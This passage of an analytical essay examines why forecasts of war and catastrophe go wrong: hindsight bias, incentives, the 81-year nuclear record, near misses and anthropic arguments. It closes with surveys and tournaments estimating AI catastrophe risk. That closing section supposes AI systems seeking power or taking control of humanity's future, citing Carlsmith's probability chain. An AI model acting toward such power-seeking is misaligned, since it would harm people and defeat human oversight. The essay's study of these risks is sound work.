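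Tetlock and colleagues suggest a reason for the second error. People may decide how aggressive a government is and stick with that impression however long the period, rather than estimating a probability for each period. Such a forecaster might put the chance of war at 50 percent over five years and 60 percent over 25. If the risk is constant, 50 percent over five years implies 97 percent over 25, and 60 percent over 25 years implies only 17 percent over five. The forecaster is therefore too alarmed about the next five years or too complacent about the next 25, depending on which figure is nearer the truth.

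People also learn less from their errors than they should, because they misremember what they expected. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory about a 34 percent chance, while those told that Britain had won gave it about 57 percent. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and knowing it still influenced them.

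He and Ruth Beyth also asked people to forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their forecasts. Most overestimated the probabilities they had originally given to events they believed had happened. This hindsight bias hides forecasting errors rather than causing them. After a war, people who failed to predict it think they half expected it, and after a peaceful decade, people who expected war may forget how worried they were. Hindsight also makes others' misses look less excusable than they were. Writing forecasts down prevents people from misremembering their own, but not from judging others' too harshly.

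Friedman found overconfidence among security officials, and it makes each of these errors more harmful. Because people can be too sure of either peace or war, overconfidence can't by itself explain which way a forecast errs.

### Why forecasters misjudge how bad a war will be

Misjudgments can also have less rational causes than in Fearon's 1904 example. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. He blamed much of this disagreement on optimism, which he traced to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", nationalist feeling and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men.

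In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), the political scientist Dominic Johnson offered a psychological explanation for such optimism. Mentally healthy people tend to overrate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects, and he suggests this helped their ancestors persevere and bluff rivals. In 2006 he and his colleagues tested the idea with a computer war game in which players led rival countries. Players overestimated how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. But the experiment doesn't show that confidence caused the attacks, since aggressive people might also be confident. The players also had no generals or cabinet to object to their decisions, as national leaders usually do.

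Fearon accepts that optimism matters but argues that wars can start without it. Two governments can agree on who would win and still fight because one misjudges how much the other cares about the dispute, or because one is declining and would rather fight now than later. The commanders of 1914 who planned for a short war while fearing a long one fit this account better than Blainey's.

Reasoning from the last war can also explain, as optimism can't, why people sometimes expect a war to be far worse than it turns out to be. The error depends on which war they have in mind. The British planners who expected 600,000 deaths from bombing relied on the air raids of the First World War. The forecasters who expected thousands of American deaths in the Gulf War of 1991 may have been thinking of Vietnam, where about 58,000 Americans died. In 2022, the quick defeats of Iraq's army in 1991 and 2003 may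 have led people to expect Ukraine's to lose quickly too.

Even if nobody made these mistakes, a war's severity would remain partly uncertain, because it depends on decisions that leaders make after the war starts. In the usual explanation of the Korean War, as Fearon describes it, North Korea misjudged America's willingness to defend the South in 1950, and the United States then misjudged China's willingness to defend the North. The second misjudgement turned a war that American forces were close to winning into three years of fighting between great powers. In June 1950, no one could have reliably estimated the war's death toll without predicting both the American and the Chinese decisions to intervene.

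The chances that other countries will join a war add up quickly. If each of three outside powers has an independent 20 percent chance of joining, the chance that at least one joins is 49 percent. Clauset also found that the sizes of wars have a heavy tail, so a forecast close to the historical average will be too high for most wars and far too low for the largest.

### What forecasters gain or lose from each kind of error

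Forecasters may also have reasons to misstate their beliefs. Suppose missing a war would damage an intelligence analyst's career twenty times as much as a false alarm. An analyst protecting their career would then warn whenever the chance of war was above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent, and most warnings given near that threshold would be false. If superiors punished both errors equally, the analyst would warn only when the chance was above one half, and so would hardly ever warn of a rare event.

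Commentators may benefit from predicting a world war, even if nobody would punish them for failing to predict one, because such predictions attract more attention than predictions of peace. Specialists also have a reason for restraint because, as Tetlock and colleagues point out, too many false alarms damage their profession's credibility. The proliferation experts they studied had a low false-alarm rate, which is evidence against the idea that expertise itself makes people alarmist. But those experts were answering a researcher's questionnaire, so the result is weak evidence of what people predict on television or in a request for funding.

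Institutions can also push their members towards a shared view, as Israel's military intelligence did in 1973. That spring, Israel put its forces on alert because Egypt seemed to be preparing for war. The intelligence branch had judged an attack unlikely, and none came. When Egyptian and Syrian troops massed again in the autumn, the branch still believed that Egypt would not attack without better weapons against Israel's air force, and it explained the movements as an exercise. It accepted that war was coming only hours before both countries attacked on 6 October.

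Being right in the spring had made the branch more confident in a theory that failed in the autumn. If Egypt had called off its attack in October as well, the same confidence would have looked like good judgement. Conformity makes a whole institution repeat any error in its leading theory, whether the error is to expect war or to expect peace. After the war, an official commission recommended removing the head of military intelligence and having other agencies make their own assessments. Separate assessments help most when the analysts draw on different evidence. If they all rely on the same theory of what the enemy needs before it will attack, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

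## Why the record is hard to interpret

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no third world war in the strict sense has broken out. This shows that some of the people who warned of either were wrong, but not all of them. Avey (2023) recalls that at the start of the nuclear age, many people feared nuclear war would soon break out unless governments banned the bomb or put it under international control. Governments did neither, so those who expected a nuclear war within a few years were mistaken. But most warnings were less definite, and 81 years is a short time to test a claim about a small yearly risk.

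### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

If the yearly risk p never changes and the years are independent, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war is (1 − p)^81. The last column of the table shows how many times more likely this outcome is at a risk of 0.1 percent a year.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Times likelier at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | 4,700 |
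| 5% | 1.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 19% | 4.7 |
| 1% | 44% | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 1 |

The record is strong evidence against a constant risk of nuclear war of 5 percent a year or more, but it favours 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only about two to one. Over a century, an annual risk of 0.1 percent adds up to about a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, while an annual risk of 1 percent adds up to 63 percent.

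Someone who thought in 1945 that the two figures were equally likely should now be about 68 percent confident in the lower one, and someone who was 80 percent sure of the higher one should still be 66 percent sure of it. Each further year without a nuclear war raises the likelihood ratio in favor of the lower figure by less than 1 percent, so the ratio would take about 330 years from 1945 to reach twenty to one. A nuclear war would have been stronger evidence, because the chance of at least one in 81 years is 56 percent at the higher risk and 8 percent at the lower, a ratio of seven to one. A single war would also have reversed the ranking of the forecasters Tetlock questioned in 1997.

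Real forecasters consider more than two possible figures. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, starts in 1962 with a best guess that the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, then adds 62 years without one. Someone who had thought the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 5 percent should lower the guess to about 0.64 percent, while someone who had been almost sure of 1 percent should lower it only to 0.99 percent. Dynomight thinks nobody could reasonably have been that sure, because the politics that might lead to a nuclear war are too complicated.

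All these figures assume a constant risk, but the real risk has surely varied. Suppose each decade has a one in ten chance of being dangerous, with a 10 percent risk of war in each of its years, and the other decades carry no risk. The average is still 1 percent a year, but the chance of 81 years without a war rises from 44 to about 58 percent, because all the risk falls in a few decades and an 81-year period may include none of them. The record then favours an annual risk of 0.1 percent over an average of 1 percent by only 1.6 to one.

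The risk may also have changed recently. If it rose to 3 percent a year in 2022, there was still an 89 percent chance of no nuclear war in the four years since. The decades of peace before 2022 are evidence about today's risk only if the risk was similar then.

### Close calls

Near misses might tell us more than the absence of war does. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles, President Kennedy put the chance of war "between one in three and even" (Stigler 2016, *The Danger of False Peril*). On 27 October, an American U-2 spy plane on a routine Arctic mission strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights had hidden the stars its pilot was steering by. According to 80,000 Hours, Soviet fighters took off to intercept the plane, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off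 to protect it. The pilot realized his mistake and left Soviet airspace before the fighters met.

On the night of 25 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who saw the data, doubted it because, according to Soviet doctrine, a first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the system could not detect their trails. He correctly reported a false alarm. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) includes this incident.

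An earlier Chatham House study, *Too Close for Comfort*, concludes from such cases that the world has been lucky, and that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. But Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had, with rare exceptions, been careful, and that nuclear war was not avoided by luck.

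The world would have been unlikely to survive many near misses if each had carried a high risk of nuclear war. In a 2021 podcast quoted in *Nuclear war anthropics*, the presenter Julia Galef said she would have given many of them about a 25 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. She added that avoiding war would then be so surprising that she doubted her ability to estimate these chances. If each of Chatham House's twelve incidents had carried a 25 percent chance, the chance of surviving them all would have been 3 percent. At 5 percent each it would have been 54 percent, and at 1 percent each, 89 percent.

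If twelve incidents over 81 years each carried a 5 percent risk of war, the average risk was about 0.8 percent a year. If each carried a 1 percent risk, the average was 0.15 percent. The disagreement between Chatham House and Tertrais is therefore much the same as the disagreement over whether the risk is 1 percent or 0.1 percent a year, and counting near misses doesn't settle it. It would help to know how many safeguards were left in each case. Petrov could not have launched anything himself. His superiors would have had to believe the alarm and decide to fire, and nobody knows whether they would have.

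Tertrais's reading is weakest where the remaining safeguards could all fail for the same reason. 80,000 Hours points out that leaders were more inclined to see an accident as hostile when tension was already high. If a commander and a general both believe that war is coming and the head of government is frightened, they are not three independent checks. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* criticizes nuclear alarmism but concedes that we don't really know why there has never been a thermonuclear war. It notes that historians can't agree even on the causes of a war that did happen, the First World War.

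### "I was almost right"

People whose forecasts have failed can also cite near misses in their defence. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock found that experts whose predictions had not come true seldom gave up the theories behind them. They said that the event had almost happened, that it would still happen later, or that something unforeseeable had prevented it. Some said they had made "the right mistake", because overestimating a threat is safer than underestimating it. Experts whose predictions had come true used such arguments much less.

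*Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* gives an example from the 1980s. American conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change, and liberals feared that President Reagan's hard line was driving it back towards Stalinism. Neither group expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's. Afterwards nearly everyone felt vindicated in some way, and conservatives said American pressure had forced the change.

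These defences are sometimes correct. A person who gave war a 40 percent chance in October 1962 may have been well calibrated, and the details of the crisis are better evidence of that than the peaceful outcome is. But people use them selectively. Anyone who excuses a failed prediction of war because war nearly came should also mark down a successful prediction of peace for the same year. Forecasters could help by saying beforehand what they would count as a near miss.

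### Warnings that prevent wars or help to cause them

A warning can also look wrong because it worked. Suppose intelligence analysts correctly put the chance that a country has decided to attack at 60 percent, and that the public warning and the military response would stop half of such attacks. There is then a 30 percent chance of a prevented attack, a 30 percent chance of an actual one and a 40 percent chance that the country had not decided to attack. If no attack happens, the chance that the warning and response prevented one is 30 out of 70, or about 43 percent. The forecast would be good either way, but nobody could tell from the outcome whether it had helped prevent a war.

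The other side's records would be the best evidence for telling a prevented war from a false alarm. Israel went on alert in the spring of 1973 and no attack came. To judge that alert, a historian would want to know whether Egypt had planned to attack that spring, when it dropped the plan, and whether its leaders mentioned the alert as a reason. If a government drew up orders to attack and cancelled them just after a warning, that would suggest the warning prevented a war. If it never drew up orders, or cancelled them before the warning, the warning was a false alarm.

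Without such records, one can still check whether governments did what a warning asked. The nuclear powers never accepted a ban or international control, which rules out the excuse for the early fears that Avey describes. The excuse is harder to rule out when governments did part of what was asked, as when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain limited their nuclear tests three years after Snow's warning. Even then, it is weak unless the person who gave the warning had said in advance how much would be enough.

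Predictions of war can also help cause war. Scientific American's *Are predictions of endless war self-fulfilling?* argues that leaders who see enemies everywhere keep their countries fearful and heavily armed, and are more likely to strike first, as Japan did in 1941 and the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

A forecast of war could persuade a leader to start one. In a made-up case, a leader expects a war now to do 40 units of damage and a war in ten years, against a stronger enemy, to do 100. If attacking now would remove the later danger, it looks less harmful than waiting whenever the chance of the later war is above 40 percent. A forecast that raises the leader's estimate of that chance from 30 to 50 percent would therefore make attacking look better than waiting. Some people who argued in 1914 for war "now rather than later" reasoned this way.

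But fear of war can restrain leaders too. Kennedy thought the odds of war were high, and he ended the crisis with a compromise that included a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Stigler is more struck that a president would start a confrontation while believing the odds were so bad. The effect of a forecast probably depends largely on whether it presents war as avoidable, since leaders who think war is coming whatever they do have a reason to strike first, while those who think talks could prevent it have a reason to negotiate. Researchers have rarely shown that a published prediction, as opposed to a government's own fears, changed a leader's mind, so the size of either effect is largely a guess.

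### Whether survivors can trust their own survival

Some philosophers have a more basic objection to taking comfort from the record. If a war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years since 1945, so survivors will always find that humanity has survived, however dangerous the past was. This is called an observer selection effect.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes the argument about natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes. It claims that people who rely on past frequencies systematically underestimate the probability of any disaster that would leave no observers. In one example, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Each period then has a 50 percent chance of no eruption and a 5 percent chance of an eruption that people survive.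 Survivors looking back will find an eruption in about one in eleven periods (5 out of 55), when the true chance is one in two.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but thinks it answers the wrong question. It assumes a known risk and works out what survivors would see, but real survivors have to infer the risk from what they see. Their long survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an eruption in each period were one in two, humanity would have had only a 0.25 percent chance of lasting ten periods, compared with 43 percent if it were one in eleven. Thomas shows that this evidence exactly offsets the tendency to see too few eruptions, so over a long history the observed frequency is a fair guide to the risk.

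Thomas also imagines a Martian who reads Earth's history and is in no danger from its volcanoes. She can obviously treat humanity's long survival as a sign that eruptions are rare. People on Earth have the same facts about volcanoes, so Thomas thinks they should draw the same conclusion, even though only the Martian could have read about humanity's extinction if it had happened.

Armstrong, in *Anthropics made easy?*, makes a similar point about the Cold War. It is true that everyone now discussing the Cold War survived it, whether it was safe or dangerous. But the question is how likely it is to have been safe, given that we survived:

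P(safe | survived) = P(safe) × P(survived | safe) / P(survived)

Survival was more likely if the Cold War was safe, so surviving should make us somewhat more confident that it was safe. Five of the seven people Armstrong asked got this wrong. Dynomight adds that the inference doesn't depend on the losers dying. If losing a game of Russian roulette only meant being sent home, the winners should draw the same conclusions about the gun.

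Thomas admits that his argument depends on a disputed premise, that people should match their confidence to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. But even those who reject his argument have little reason to apply the selection effect to most wars. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* points out that many people would have survived an all-out nuclear war between the superpowers. By its reasoning, the distortion depends on how much smaller today's population would be if such a war had happened. The table applies this reasoning to the choice between a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and one of 1 percent, weighting each possible history in proportion to its present population.

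| Population today if there had been a nuclear war, compared with the actual one | How strongly 81 years without one favour 0.1% over 1% |
|---|---|
| The same | 2.1 to 1 |
| Half | 1.6 to 1 |
| A tenth | 1.1 to 1 |
| Nobody | Not at all |

The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the world's population. Another war on that scale would have left billions of people alive to look back on it, so a selection effect can't explain why there hasn't been one. The same reasoning applies to the near misses. According to one reply to *Nuclear war anthropics*, if many of them had been truly dangerous, many possible histories would include people living in the aftermath of a limited nuclear war, and we would be more likely to find ourselves in one of those histories.

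Another reply argues that only the number of people left to think about such questions matters. If a war that killed a billion people cut that number to a tenth, which is the reply's guess, the evidence would fall to 1.1 to one. But it is hard to see why only these people should count, since a farmer who survived a nuclear war would also know that it had happened.

### Predictions that nobody can score

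Many predictions are consistent with any outcome. In the Scientific American article, for example, the military historian Peter Mansoor says that it may be "decades or even a century" before there is another major war, that there might never be one, and that he wouldn't rule it out. That is a sensible answer to a journalist's question about whether war would ever end. Such remarks become a problem only when people later count them as successful or failed forecasts.

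Vague wording lets forecasters claim more success than they have earned. Readers take "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent, so a commentator who describes war that way can choose the meaning after the outcome is known.

| What the forecaster said | Log score if war comes | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "A real possibility", later read as 80% or 20% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
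| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.22 |

The commentator gets the good score in both cases without knowing anything about the chance of war. Leaving out the date, as Toynbee did in 1950, has a similar effect.

Some people leave out the date because they don't know it, not because they are being evasive. A geologist may know that a fault will cause an earthquake without knowing the decade, and someone who thinks an alliance system is unstable may be in the same position. They can still give a probability for each of several periods, as Tetlock's forecasters did for nuclear war over 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The 10-year forecasts can be scored within a decade, and if they score poorly, there is less reason to trust the longer ones.

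## Warnings of AI catastrophe compared with warnings of war

Some experts now warn that AI could kill a large part of humanity or permanently take control of its future. Nothing like this has ever happened, and most of the warnings cover decades, so these warnings have many of the same problems as predictions of nuclear war. But the evidence behind them is different, and in some ways weaker.

Warnings of AI catastrophe reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a resignation post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. These figures, like the finding that 40 percent of strategists expected a world war, mean little unless readers know who answered and what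 they were asked.

### What AI experts say

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart. In one version of the survey's question, 1,321 respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The question had no deadline, so, as with Toynbee's prediction of a worse war, only the event itself could prove the answers right or wrong.

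Newer figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's regular survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. In May and June 2026 the institute asked this panel, known as LEAP, about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the world's population dies within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths, about twelve times as many as in the Second World War.

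The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers separately for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
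| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

At a constant rate, a 10 percent risk by 2100 is about 0.14 percent a year. The nuclear experts surveyed in 2024 put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.24 percent a year, but their threshold was only 10 million deaths. The median LEAP expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow.

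Surveys with lower thresholds for catastrophe produce much higher estimates. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and single hurricanes have cost that much. An expert could therefore answer "more than 10 percent" in this survey and "less than 1 percent" in the other without contradicting themselves.

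Estimates also depend on how the question is worded and who is asked. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, members of the public were asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median answer was 5 percent. According to *A major flaw* (2025), asking for the answer as "1 in X" lowered it by a factor of 750,000, which would make it 1 in 15 million. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a slightly changed version of the question put to researchers in 2023. The median answer was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure, probably in large part because people who were already worried chose to attend.

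In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the researchers' question. The median answer was 10 percent, and 90 percent of the models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' did, but that doesn't make the estimate more credible, because the models learned from human writing, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

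### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough comparison of AI with nuclear weapons comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their arguments and revised their answers. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

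The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for questions beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. The method assumes that the best way to predict other careful people's answers is to think hard about the question oneself.

The table combines the AI results that Hadshar reports with the nuclear results from the Forecasting Research Institute. A catastrophe again means that more than 10 percent of people die within five years. Extinction here includes cases where fewer than 5,000 people survive.

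| Outcome | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear extinction | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
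| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe almost six times as high as superforecasters did, while nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe only twice as high. But for extinction by 2100, the experts' estimates were seven to eight times the superforecasters' for both dangers. The institute suspects that nuclear experts and superforecasters disagreed less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Only 13 nuclear experts and about 30 AI experts answered, so their median estimates are rough.

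The AI experts' estimate of 12 percent is slightly higher than the LEAP experts' 2026 estimate, even the one that assumes rapid progress. Four years of fast progress in AI have therefore not led to a higher expert estimate, but the two groups contain different people, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

In the teams' discussions, forecasters with low forecasts stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, since millions live in remote places. They also expected governments to regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems. Those with high forecasts replied that AI could use biological or nuclear weapons, that it might need to succeed only once, and that people would hand over control because AI would be much more efficient.

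Few participants changed their minds after four months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this is easier to explain if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing that nobody could soon prove them wrong, than if they weighed the evidence impartially. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Impartial forecasters could show the same pattern, because someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should give a low probability of catastrophe by 2030 and a high one by 2100. The paper also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run, which is harder to reconcile with impartial reasoning.

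The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The other half were worried experts suggested by the study's funder and by members of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on reducing the risk of human extinction. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause extinction or an almost permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried experts' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI.

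Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The two sides also differed little about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that one of the most informative questions found, due to be answered by 2030, would close only about 5 percent of the gap between them. Both sides thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at almost all economically useful mental work.

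The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected it by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were similar, with median probabilities of 30 and 40 percent that AI would cause human extinction, a population collapse or very low well-being.

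Forecasters who gave low probabilities could still be concerned. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." When superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament divided a small amount of extra money among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### How accurate the forecasters have been so far

The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

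| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 percent has a log score of 3.77, and the other group's forecast of 8.6 percent has a score of 2.45. Lower scores are better, and both are far worse than the 0.69 that a forecast of 50 percent would have scored.

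Over all the resolved questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both had expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change. The institute found no significant link between a person's accuracy and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. These results don't support the conclusion that superforecasters also underestimate the danger.

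This result also weakens an earlier argument for the low forecasts, which was that people with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk during the tournament. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3 percent instead of 12. But this group was only five people, and superforecasters did well at reciprocal scoring mainly because they were good at predicting one another's forecasts. Scores based on real events give no reason to prefer the low forecasts.

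Mistakes about the pace of progress probably explain only part of the disagreement. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. Superforecasters who wrongly doubted that such AI would arrive by 2070 should therefore have given a figure about four times higher, but this would still be only a sixth of the experts' estimate under the same assumption.

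Some people who work closer to AI have forecast its progress more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that one group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of that group also saw more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their accuracy is a good reason to trust their forecasts of next year's test scores, but a much weaker reason to accept their estimates of that risk, which depends on what people and AI systems do once those abilities exist.

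### Whether failed predictions of doom discredit this one

Some people dismiss warnings about AI because earlier warnings about technology did not come true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that the many predictions of technological apocalypse suggest a common pattern in how such fears spread, though it accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning. algon33, in *The doomers were right*, recalls that Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee.

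The argument runs as follows:

1. People have often predicted that a new technology would bring disaster.
2. Those predictions were wrong.
3. The prediction about AI is of the same kind.
4. Therefore it is wrong too.

People have often predicted disaster, and at least about war they have sometimes been right. Grew and Snow were wrong, but Engels and Moltke foresaw a long and ruinous war, and one began in the summer of 1914. That spring, Brailsford could have cited more than twenty years of peace since Moltke's speech as proof that such warnings fail. People have also failed to expect some disasters. The record on technology is mixed too, since people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol.

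The argument depends on whether AI is more like coffee or more like leaded petrol, and picking an example from one list can't settle that. The blogger Scott Alexander criticised the coffee comparison in 2024. The comparison is flawed because one failed warning shows only that warnings can fail. To show that warnings usually fail, someone would have to collect them without knowing how they turned out, and also count the disasters that nobody predicted. The famous predictions of war are a biased sample for the same reason.

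A long list of false alarms would show that a warning is weak evidence of danger, not that AI is safe. If 1 in 100 new technologies is catastrophic, and people warn of danger from 90 percent of the catastrophic ones and 45 percent of the others, then a warning raises the chance that a technology is catastrophic from 1 percent to about 2 percent. If people warn about every new technology, a warning leaves the chance at 1 percent.

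Suppose, however, that warnings about technology do form a single class, and that fifty in a row have failed. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that the next one comes true as

(successes + 1) / (warnings + 2) = 1/52, or about 2 percent

That is no lower than the LEAP experts' figure for 2100 if AI progress is slow. The median researcher in 2023 put the risk at 5 percent, and so also thought that the disaster would probably not happen. The argument from failed predictions is therefore a fair reply to people who are sure that AI will destroy humanity, but a weak one to those who put the risk at a few percent.

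### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments must be able to justify restricting people's freedom, and that nobody can justify any particular probability of extinction by AI.

Insurers justify their estimates of car accidents with records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because a physical theory connects the many small impacts with the rare large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such theory for AI. The nearest substitute is a chain of guesses. Hadshar describes how the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would seek power in ways that caused over a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. He multiplied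 the chances that

- building sufficiently advanced AI becomes possible and affordable (65 percent);
- people have strong incentives to build and use it (80 percent);
- making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use (40 percent);
- some of these systems then seek power and do that much harm (65 percent).

The result is about 14 percent. If each of the four figures were a fifth lower, it would be 5.5 percent, and no data could show which set of guesses is better.

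Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's good record on other questions proves little about their forecasts of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1 percent. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from their log scores that the other is better, and about a trillion to tell from their Brier scores.

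Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. The tournament offers some support for this, since about 42 percent of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of its superforecasters, who gave much lower estimates of the risk. But Narayanan and Kapoor overstate their case when they add that the log score makes it rational to report the high end of one's range. As they concede in a note, it rewards reporting the average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 percent should report about 5 percent.

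One reader replied that uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a claim about probability, and they give no better evidence for it. They had already argued that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

Another reply is that forecasters who refuse to give numbers are left with words such as "negligible", which people understand in different ways. Numbers also make changes of opinion visible. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the LEAP panel repeats some of its questions,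 which makes it possible to track changes of opinion about AI too. The comparison is imperfect because forecasters of the invasion could watch troops and blood supplies move, while it is less clear what would count as a similar sign of an AI catastrophe.

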